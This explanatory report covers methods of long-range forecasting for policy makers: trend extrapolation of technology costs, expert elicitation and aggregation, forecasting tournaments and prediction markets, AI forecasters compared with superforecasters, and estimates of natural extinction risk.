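The modellers called their results projections rather than forecasts, but anyone who used them as forecasts would have expected solar power in 2020 to cost nearly four times what it did. Way and colleagues think an important reason is that many models set a minimum cost and limit how fast countries can install new equipment. Real costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. Simple extrapolation would have been much more accurate, though it would also have overestimated the cost.

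These assumptions affect large decisions. When Way and colleagues used Wright's law for solar, wind, batteries and hydrogen equipment, they found about an 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels by around 2050 would cost less than keeping them. That result compares total costs up to 2070, so it depends on extrapolating for about five decades. If the transition is fast, their 95% range for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

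The record since 2020 is mixed. Solar installation costs have fallen 87% since 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) figures reported in pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). That is an average of about 13% a year. But the cost of solar electricity has stopped falling for now. It rose by 0.6% in 2024, even though installation costs fell by more than 10% that year. IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2024* (2025) attributes the rise to financing costs, the mix of countries that were building, and how much electricity the new plants produce for their size. The cost of solar electricity rose again in 2025, from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*.

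The research firm BloombergNEF did not predict the pause. It had forecast a cost of $35 for one common type of solar plant in 2025, but the actual cost was $39 (PV Tech's *Solar LCOE saw ‘anomalous’ 6% rise between 2024 and 2025* (2026)).

Farmer and Lafond's forecast from 2013 implies a median solar module price of $0.22 a watt for 2026, or about $0.31 in today's money if general prices in the United States have risen by 40% since then. In September, modules cost $0.11 a watt in China and $0.30 in the United States, according to *Solar Panel Prices 2026* (Fazal, 2026). The American price is almost exactly the inflation-adjusted median, and the Chinese price is about a third of it. Both are inside the forecast's 95% range, but that range runs from $0.06 to $1.70, which covers most plausible prices. The method gave about an 11% chance of a price as low as the Chinese one.

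Nagy and colleagues extrapolated the cost of electricity from rooftop solar, using data up to 2009. Their trend implies about $35 per megawatt-hour in 2025. Electricity from large solar farms costs about two thirds as much, which gives $23, or around $35 after inflation, compared with IRENA's figure of $44. So the trend in module prices gave too high a forecast for Chinese panels, while the trend in electricity costs gave a forecast that was somewhat too low. A ministry could have followed either trend and believed it was forecasting "the cost of solar".

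### When extrapolation fails

Growth slows as a market fills. If 8% of households own a device and the share has doubled every year, it cannot double four more times, because that would take it to 128%. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top, and the early data do not show where the top is. Under Wright's law, cost reductions slow down too. If an industry has made 1,000 units and now makes a steady 500 a year, cumulative production doubles in two years, but the next two doublings take four years and eight years. If each doubling cuts cost by 20%, the yearly fall in cost drops from 10.6% to 5.4% and then to 2.8%. Solar has not obviously reached this stage, since the world added more than 500 gigawatts in 2025, according to IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026). Way and colleagues also mention some evidence that technologies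 keep improving at their old pace after their markets fill, as Moore's law implies.

A new technical approach can break a trend in either direction. Around 2008, laboratories switched to a new generation of machines for reading DNA, and the cost fell far faster than before, so a forecast based on the old method would have been much too pessimistic. Breaks like this produce a large σ. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of DNA sequencing fell by 57% in a typical year, but σ was 0.83. Even one year ahead, a 95% range would run from less than a tenth of the current cost to more than double it.

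Economic limits matter most for technologies that consume a scarce resource. Engineers have become far better at finding and extracting coal, oil and gas, but the easy deposits run out first, and inflation-adjusted prices are close to what they were 140 years ago. Coal-fired electricity became cheaper for part of the twentieth century as power stations improved, until fuel made up most of the cost. Nuclear power in the United States became two to three times more expensive, and for several decades experts underestimated its cost by a factor of about three.

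These cases also limit the usefulness of the error formula. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13, including nuclear electricity and crude oil, because their data showed no statistically significant improvement. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but someone forecasting the cost of a young technology doesn't have its whole record and can't yet know whether it will improve. Way and colleagues believe that the vast majority of technologies have not become cheaper over time. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use.

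A measure can also stop tracking technological progress. The price of a television is a poor measure of progress if the picture keeps getting better, and scores on an AI benchmark stop being informative once systems approach full marks. Solar prices now reflect trade policy and a glut as well as technology. The median price of modules imported into the United States has risen by more than 40% since new tariffs took effect (Casey, 2026, *Price of US solar module imports up more than 40%*). In China, weak demand pushed the price of wafers, the silicon slices that become solar cells, below the cost of making them (Casey, 2026, *Weak demand sends Chinese solar wafer prices below production costs*). A trend fitted to those Chinese prices would partly extrapolate manufacturers' losses.

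Even the cost of solar electricity may be the wrong measure for a grid operator, because people also want power after sunset. According to IRENA figures reported in pv magazine, electricity from solar plants with enough batteries to supply power around the clock costs $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in very sunny regions.

### How earlier long-range forecasts turned out

Hindcasts test a method on old data, but they can't show how well people forecast when they don't know the outcome. Researchers measure that by counting how many old published forecasts came true. Their results differ widely, mostly because they counted different things.

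*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) studied 300 forecasts that gave a year for a technological event. It counted a forecast as successful if its error was at most 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more about technology, population, the economy and other subjects.

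In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) took 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army technologists judged whether each technology existed, and could give partial credit. A technology counted as existing if a system had been tested anywhere in the world, even if no army had adopted it.

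| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 300, technology only | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435, six subjects | Event within 30% of the forecast period | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, military technology | Working system by 2020, partial credit allowed | 76% on average |

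Much of the gap between 14% and 76% could come from how the forecasts were scored, rather than from disagreement about whether anyone can forecast technology 20 years ahead. If someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain robot in 2020, and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as fully correct. It would fail under the 30% rule, which would require the robot to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. The looser standard may be enough for a defence ministry deciding what to research, but a ministry deciding when to replace its tanks needs the stricter one.

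Selection also raised the 76% figure. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, such as "growing role of information". They also removed caveats, so that "X may be available if research goes well" became "X will be available". The list included a prediction that an aerial gunship would carry an electromagnetic gun and another that no ground or air platform would have one. Nobody counted the important technologies that all five writers had missed. Kott and Perconti consider such a miss at least as serious as a false prediction, because an enemy may have built the weapon that nobody foresaw.

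Mullins's study has different weaknesses. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned it, chose the documents. Of 761 forecasts that seemed clear enough to assess, Mullins's team could establish the outcome of only 435, and 41% of those needed at least moderate interpretation. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted that soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament" by 1984. The bazooka, which fits that description, had been in service since 1942, so they presumably meant something else.

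The study's best-known result is that forecasts from numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time and those from experts only 16%. The comparison can't show how much of this difference is due to the method rather than the subject or the particular group of experts. Of the 61 expert forecasts, 60 came from RAND's 1964 Delphi exercise. The trend forecasts came from three documents, including a United Nations report on urban population, which is probably easier to predict than inventions.

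Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time. Her test only checked whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method is better. With outliers removed, the experts scored 17%, below the 21% expected from guessing. Open Philanthropy found the results difficult to learn from, as it explains in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*.

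In three studies, forecasts about computing and related technologies were more accurate than other forecasts. Kott and Perconti's forecasters averaged 87% on technologies for gathering, processing or disrupting information and 65% on those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel to judge 100 predictions that two futurists had published in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of all the predictions to be good and timely, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributes this difference to the steady fall in computing costs, which was already visible in 1967 and gave forecasters a trend to follow.

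Where a technology has no past trend of improvement, forecasters have to rely more on judgement. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. A ministry could use both, asking specialists whether a new kind of battery will ever reach the market and using cost trends to estimate when it will be cheap enough to buy.

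## Collecting and combining the judgement of experts and forecasters

A ministry that asks one specialist when a new battery will reach the market gets an answer with that person's blind spots. Asking twenty is better, but someone then has to decide whether they should see each other's answers, whether to give the better forecasters more weight, and how to combine twenty numbers into one. The most senior or talkative may sway the others if they meet in a room, but they can't learn from each other if they have no contact at all.

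### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the early 1950s so that experts could exchange information without meeting. An organiser sends every expert the same questionnaire and returns an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the range containing the middle half of them. The experts revise their answers, and those far from the median explain why. The organiser passes on these reasons and repeats the process until the answers stop changing much.

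In the first Delphi experiment, seven experts played a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a set amount. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart. The highest of their first estimates was 100 times the lowest (5,000 bombs against 50), while the highest of their last was about twice the lowest (360 against 167). Since nobody could check the answer, the experiment showed only that Delphi brings experts' estimates closer together. Dalkey and Helmer acknowledged that they had led the experts to some extent by choosing which information to pass on.

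Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them around 2000 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and equally accurate in two. Many of the participants were students answering general knowledge questions rather than experts forecasting inventions.

Helmer and Theodore Gordon ran a RAND forecasting exercise in 1964. Its 82 respondents, in six panels, answered four questionnaires about two months apart. They were about right on a Moon landing, which they expected around 1970. But they also expected automatic translation in the early 1970s, and fusion power and a landing on Mars in the mid-1980s.

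Japan's government has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, with thousands of experts and hundreds of possible developments in each. About twenty years after the first survey, evaluators judged that about two thirds of its developments had happened at least in part, but only a little over a quarter in full. These rates look much better than the 16% in Mullins's sample of expert forecasts, nearly all from RAND, partly because the evaluators counted any development that had happened by the time of the evaluation, whatever year the experts had given.

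Delphi's main weakness is that readers can mistake agreement for knowledge. An expert may move towards the median after hearing a good argument, or just to avoid writing another explanation, and people with unusual views may drop out. An official who commissions a Delphi study should therefore ask for the first-round answers as well as the final ones. If the range narrowed but nobody offered a new reason, the narrowing is only weak evidence that the final answers are more accurate.

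### Weighting experts by their performance

Delphi normally gives every expert an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Along with the main questions, the experts answer ten or more test questions from their own field. The organiser knows the answers to these, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, they give a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of being above.

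The organiser then computes two scores. The calibration score measures how well the true answers match the stated chances. For a perfectly calibrated expert, in the long run, 5% of true answers fall below the low value, 45% between the low value and the median, 45% between the median and the high value, and 5% above the high value. An expert's mismatch with these shares is 2N × Σ s ln(s/p), where N is the number of questions, p is each expected share and s is the share the expert achieved. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least that large by chance, which the organiser reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off.

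Suppose Anna and Ben each answer ten test questions. For Anna, one true answer falls below her low value, four fall in each middle interval and one falls above her high value. Her mismatch is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83. Ben is overconfident, with three true answers below his low value, two in each middle interval and three above his high value. His mismatch is 15.0 and his calibration score is 0.002. Even if his narrow ranges give him three times Anna's information score, she gets about 150 times his weight.

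Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies that clients had commissioned. It outperformed equal weighting in 32 studies when judged on the same test questions used to set the weights, but that comparison favours it. When they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and judged the result on the rest, it outperformed equal weighting in 26 studies. Its ranges were about half as wide as those from equal weighting in information terms, but its calibration was somewhat worse.

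Weighting experts by their answers to test questions depends on finding questions that resemble the real one. This is fairly easy for ice sheets, which are measured every year. In 2019, a team led by Jonathan Bamber used the method with 22 specialists and put the chance of seas rising by over two metres by 2100 at more than 5% if the world warmed by 5°C. For an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI, nobody knows which test questions would identify the best judges. A strict cut-off for test scores can also leave one or two people with nearly all the weight.

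### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments test forecasters on real events. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political experts in the 1980s. He found that specialists were barely more accurate than chance, which raised the question of whether anyone could do better.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency for the American intelligence services, paid for a large forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Five research teams forecast the same questions, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date, and IARPA scored their daily probabilities. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions to measure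 what helped. About an hour of training in probability and base rates improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and working in teams improved it by about 23% in the first year.

The project also picked out its best performers as "superforecasters". Murphy and colleagues explain that most qualified by scoring in the top 2% in a year of the tournament. In the second year the first 60 worked together in elite teams, and their accuracy improved, whereas lucky guessers would have slipped back towards the average. They scored above average on tests of reasoning and open-mindedness, revised their forecasts often and in small steps, and distinguished between probabilities as close as 60% and 65%. A later analysis by Ville Satopää and colleagues attributed about half of the accuracy gains from training, teamwork and selection to less random scatter ("noise") in people's judgements, and the rest to better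 information and less bias. Because the superforecasters worked in elite teams, it is hard to say how much of their lead came from talent and how much from working with other strong forecasters.

People often say that superforecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had secret information. That figure comes from comparing the combined survey forecasts of all the project's volunteers with prices in the analysts' internal prediction market, so the two sets of forecasts differed in how they were combined as well as in who made them.

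The more important limit is that most of the tournament's questions closed within a few months and almost none took much more than a year, so its results show little about forecasts for 2040. Tetlock and colleagues later examined forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Even for short-term forecasts, it is unclear whether officials should prefer superforecasters to specialists. In the XPT, a 2022 tournament on long-term risks, the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

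### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If the contract sells for 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true figure is 50% can expect to profit by buying, which pushes the price up. Trading therefore both collects and combines judgements, and people who bet more have more influence on the price.

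A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Governments are most interested in consequential subjects, so good average calibration is only partly reassuring.

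Skilled forecasters can sometimes beat a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that, on the day before the November 2026 election, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 across 16 US Senate races and the prediction market Polymarket had 0.101. Those figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided, but the superforecasters score better whichever party wins there. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, sells superforecasters' work and did the scoring itself. The races also shared a national swing to the Democrats, so they provide far fewer than 16 independent tests.

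Prediction markets work badly for distant events because traders' money is tied up until the contracts pay out. If savings earn 4% a year, a guaranteed payment of $1 in ten years is worth about 68 cents today. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if an event with a 50% chance happens should then sell for about 34 cents, and an official who read the price as a probability would put the chance at only 34%. An exchange can fix this by paying interest on deposits, but that doesn't help with extinction, because a trader who correctly bets that it will happen can never collect.

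### Five forecasts and three answers

Outside a prediction market, someone has to combine the individual forecasts. Suppose five people estimate the chance of a disaster at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%. The mean is 36.6 ÷ 5 = 7.3%, and the median is 1%. Another common method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The five odds are 0.0010, 0.0050, 0.0101, 0.0526 and 0.4286. Their geometric mean, the fifth root of their product, is 0.0163, which converts back to a probability of 0.0163 ÷ 1.0163 = 1.6%.

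If a precaution is worth its cost only when the chance is above 5%, an official who takes the mean of the five forecasts will buy it, but one who combines the same forecasts by either of the other two methods will not.

| Individual forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 30% | 7.3% | 1% | 1.6% |
| The same, but the highest is 60% | 13.3% | 1% | 2.0% |
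| The same, but the lowest is one in a million | 7.3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 40%, 45%, 50%, 60%, 70% | 53% | 50% | 53% |

For everyday probabilities, as in the last row, the choice of method hardly matters. For small ones, the highest forecast largely determines the mean, while a very low forecast can sharply reduce the geometric mean. One person who moves from one in a thousand to one in a million cuts the geometric mean to a quarter of its value, and one who says zero makes it zero. Neither change affects the median. This resistance to single forecasts protects the median from careless answers, but it also discards a well-founded warning from a single expert.

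The best way to average forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If only one of five forecasters understands the danger and the official has no idea which, the official should weight them equally and use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. If all five are weighing the same evidence with some error, the geometric mean of their odds is more natural. With this method, if new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too. A report on a small risk should give all the individual forecasts, or at least more than one average.

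The Good Judgment Project also pushed its combined forecasts away from 50%, a step called extremising. If several people reach 70% for partly different reasons, someone who knew all the reasons would be more confident than any of them. One way to extremise a forecast is to raise its odds to a power greater than one. Squaring the odds turns 70% into 84%, which may be sensible, but it also turns the 1.6% in the example into 0.03%. No tournament has shown that such an adjustment is safe for rare disasters.

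Adding forecasters makes an average more accurate only to the extent that their errors differ. If every forecaster's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of n forecasts has an error variance of σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, the variance falls to 28% of a single forecaster's. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 82%, and no number of forecasters can bring it below 80%. Experts who trained in the same department and read the same reports may make similar errors, so the average of twenty such experts may be little more accurate than the average of two.

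### How the LEAP panel works

LEAP, the survey behind several forecasts in the earlier sections, combines parts of these methods. It surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and a sample of the general public. Murphy and colleagues chose experts whom policy makers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies, and policy specialists. Keeping the three groups separate lets readers see whether a result depends on which group answered.

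For a quantity such as electricity use, panellists give a median estimate, a value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below, and another they think it has a 75% chance of falling below. LEAP usually reports the median of the experts' medians. Where several probabilities must add up to 100%, it reports averages because the medians might not. Panellists also explain their answers. In the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words.

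Murphy and colleagues also combined all the experts' ranges into one distribution for each question. Across questions, 49% of the total variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. An official who looked only at the spread of the experts' medians would therefore miss about half of the uncertainty.

Unlike Cooke's method, LEAP does not weight its experts by accuracy. Many of its questions will not resolve for years, though the shorter-run ones will eventually provide a track record. Until then, its experts deserve attention for their knowledge of AI, and its superforecasters for their record on mostly unrelated questions.

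### AI systems as forecasters

Officials can now also ask AI systems for forecasts. A specialised AI forecaster is usually a program built around several language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one built by the company Cassi AI. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another examines their reasoning and produces the final probability.

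The main advantage of AI forecasters is speed. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take a skilled human forecaster a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. De Neufville works with the company that built that system, but a year earlier he had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

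The Institute's ForecastBench is the main test of AI systems against superforecasters. Each round has 250 questions generated from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and 250 taken from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The systems forecast future events, so they cannot have learned the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. Many earlier claims that AI matched top forecasters came from tests on past events, where a search result could reveal the answer.

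A forecaster with perfect foresight would score 100, and one who always said 50% would score 50. The score is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. Harford reports that by autumn 2026 superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8, ordinary people 62.8, and language models without special tuning just over 61. The superforecasters' score corresponds to an adjusted Brier score of 0.097 and the ordinary people's to 0.138.

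AI has probably matched superforecasters sooner than most people expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports the results of a LEAP survey, published in February 2026, on when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark score. The median superforecaster thought it would happen by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gave a simple extrapolation of past scores, which pointed to parity in November 2026. The Institute announced in July that AI had probably reached parity. The extrapolation was a better guide than the survey, even allowing for the fact that matching superforecasters is easier than beating them.

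### The dispute over parity

In July, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so the data give no good reason to reject equality. This does not show that the two are equally accurate, because a small or noisy sample can produce the same result. The Institute also warned that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

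The extrapolation is necessary because the superforecasters have not been tested since July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch, writing for Good Judgment, points out that the superforecasters and the newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions, and invites the leading AI companies to a contest on shared questions. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend its forecasters, but these facts about the test are not in dispute. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

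Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. On market questions, forecasters see a recent price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, reports that repeating the price would have scored 70.9 on the market questions in August 2026. The benchmark's own basic models scored about 68 with the price and 52 without it, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

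The same analysis also weakens Good Judgment's case, because the superforecasters saw market prices too. They scored 75.6 on these questions and Cassi's system scored 76.6, both more than copying the market price would have scored. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After correcting for the number of entries tested, none did significantly better, though the superforecasters and Cassi came closest. The superforecasters' score is based on only 57 resolved market questions, which count for as much in the overall score as 521 database questions.

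Metaculus runs a contest in which a team of ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems forecast the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the AI systems cannot copy them. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals won. In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team scored −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% range from −4.9 to 2.4. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer score was −0.26, too small a gap to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

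This is better evidence than the ForecastBench comparison because both sides faced the same questions in the same season. Hatch replies that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters, who qualify through a different process and work in teams. That is true, but the difference between two groups of excellent forecasters is unlikely to be large enough to restore a gap like the one in 2025.

The Metaculus results also show the effect of shared errors. In spring, the best AI system alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten systems scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 systems scored −12.1. Many weak systems dilute a few strong ones, and even strong ones may make the same mistakes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites research which found that the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated. The most accurate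 individual models therefore do not necessarily make the best team.

All of these contests mostly use questions that resolve within weeks or months. The spring Metaculus questions, for example, covered events up to May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. A ministry can reasonably use an AI forecaster for such questions, and can ask far more of them than it could afford to put to a human panel.

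Policy questions are often conditional. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Forecasting researchers he spoke to thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters. To find out whether AI can predict the effect of a decision, the Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Unlike governments testing a real policy, researchers can reload a saved game, change one choice and play on many times.

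## Estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened

Researchers have to estimate the chance of human extinction from indirect evidence, because history has run only once and humanity has survived so far. They can't replay it many times and count the collapses, as they could with a civilisation in a computer game. The indirect evidence includes records of smaller disasters, the length of time people have existed, and knowledge of the steps that would lead to a disaster. Where even that is missing, researchers ask people to estimate the chance.

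*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 66 sources that gave estimates of this kind. It informally rated each method for rigour, meaning how well it uses the limited evidence available, and for how well it handles uncertainty.

| Evidence | Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's place in its own history | Philosophical arguments | Very low | Very low |
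| Past events | Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low |
| How a system could fail | Fault trees | Medium | Low |
| Detailed science of a hazard | Adapted climate, pandemic or asteroid models | High | High |
| One person's opinion | Individual judgement | Low to medium | Very low |
| Many people's opinions | Averaged surveys | Medium | Low |
| Opinions after training or discussion | Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium |

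The detailed models did best, but only specialists can adapt them, and their builders rarely had extreme outcomes in mind. Of the 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI.

### Scaling up from smaller events

Extrapolation works best for asteroids, because small ones hit the Earth often enough to leave a record. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) lists estimates that an asteroid at least 1 km across hits about every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km across about every 6 million years. Impacts therefore become about 12 times rarer when the minimum width is five times larger.

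To estimate how often larger asteroids hit, a forecaster can assume a power law, in which impact frequency is proportional to diameter raised to a fixed power −α. Here 5^α = 12, so α = ln 12 ÷ ln 5 = 1.54. Doubling the diameter to 10 km, roughly the size of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, makes an impact 2^1.54 = 2.9 times rarer. Such an impact would happen about once every 17 million years, a chance of about 1 in 170,000 per century.

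That figure is probably too high. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit 66 million years ago, and geologists know of no impact as large since then. If such impacts happened once every 17 million years on average, the chance of a gap this long would be only about 2%. The two starting estimates also come from different studies, and any error in the slope of the line between them causes a larger error in the estimate the further the line extends.

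Some people might survive an impact, so the chance of extinction may be lower than the chance of an impact. If one in ten impacts by 10 km asteroids killed everyone, the chance of extinction this way would be about 1 in 1.7 million per century. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, since no human has lived through such an impact. Astronomers can improve on this estimate by tracking individual large asteroids and checking whether any is on course to hit Earth.

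Short records can also make a real risk look like zero. Beard and colleagues use the example of an asteroid impact with a true chance of 0.4% a year. There is a 67% chance (0.996^100) that a century of records contains no such impact, in which case an analyst who counted only hits would estimate the rate at zero. Counting near misses as well gives a better estimate. A circle around the Earth with ten times its radius has 100 times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids pass through it for each one that hits. The same century would bring about 40 of these passes, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 16%.

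For wars and pandemics, the estimate can depend almost entirely on which curve the forecaster chooses. Suppose a type of disaster kills at least one million people ten times a century and at least ten million once a century. A power law and an exponential curve can both fit these two rates exactly. On the power law, every tenfold increase in deaths makes the disaster ten times rarer, so one that kills at least a billion people has about a 1% chance per century. On the exponential curve, every nine million additional deaths make it ten times rarer, so the chance is one in 10^110. According to Beard and colleagues, researchers have used power laws for deaths from biological weapons and an exponential curve for deaths from influenza.

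### What 200,000 years of survival shows

Scaling covers one known hazard at a time, so it misses hazards nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead use the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. This puts an upper limit on the combined risk from all natural causes, known and unknown.

If natural causes produce a constant yearly extinction rate μ, the probability of surviving for t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−200), which is effectively zero, so the true rate must be lower. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rule out any rate that would make humanity's survival less likely than one in a million:

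e^(−200,000μ) ≥ 1/1,000,000

μ ≤ ln(1,000,000) ÷ 200,000 = 13.8 ÷ 200,000 = 0.000069

The natural extinction rate is therefore below about 1 in 14,000 a year, or 0.7% a century. A less cautious estimate rules out any rate that would have given humanity less than a one-in-ten chance of surviving this long, which lowers the limit to 1 in 87,000 a year. Applying the same standard to the whole genus *Homo*, which emerged about two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. These are all upper limits, so the true rate could be much lower.

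One objection to inferring low risk from a long record of survival is that observers can exist only where their ancestors survived. If natural disasters destroyed all but one of a thousand planets with intelligent species, the survivors would still see an unbroken record and might conclude that their planet was safe. This observation selection effect seems to make any record of survival worthless as evidence.

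Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still evidence about the extinction rate. Suppose that extinction typically comes within 1,000 years, and that a species needs a million years on average to become able to study its own past, with the same small chance each year. Nearly every species dies out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years on average, because the slower ones are already extinct. Their records would be about that long, so a record of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high rate. In this model, the selection effect raises the one-in-a-million limit by a factor of only about 1.2, to roughly 1 in 12,000 a year.

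This reply fails if becoming an observer takes a fixed time. If nobody could have developed science in less than 200,000 years, every observer would see a record at least that long, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible. At a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about one in 500 million (their paper gives one in 200 million). They question why someone who accepts that much luck in surviving should rule out observers developing early by luck. Archaeological evidence also suggests that the timing was flexible, since some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

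The limit is also consistent with evidence that does not depend on human survival. The highest fossil-based estimate for mammals is about 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, and mass extinctions have happened about once every 30 million years.

The doomsday argument also starts from the age of humanity, but its results are much less reliable. One version treats the present as a random moment in human history. The present then has a 2.5% chance of falling in the last 2.5% of that history, in which case humanity has less than 200,000 ÷ 39 ≈ 5,100 years left. Another version gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. Beard and colleagues rate such arguments lowest for rigour, though they think the arguments may help someone choose a starting estimate before looking at other evidence.

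The survival limit covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, so it does not apply to nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Policy makers can still use it to test claims about natural hazards that modern life has made worse. For example, if a natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, then modern conditions such as air travel and large cities must have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by 870 under the strictest limit.

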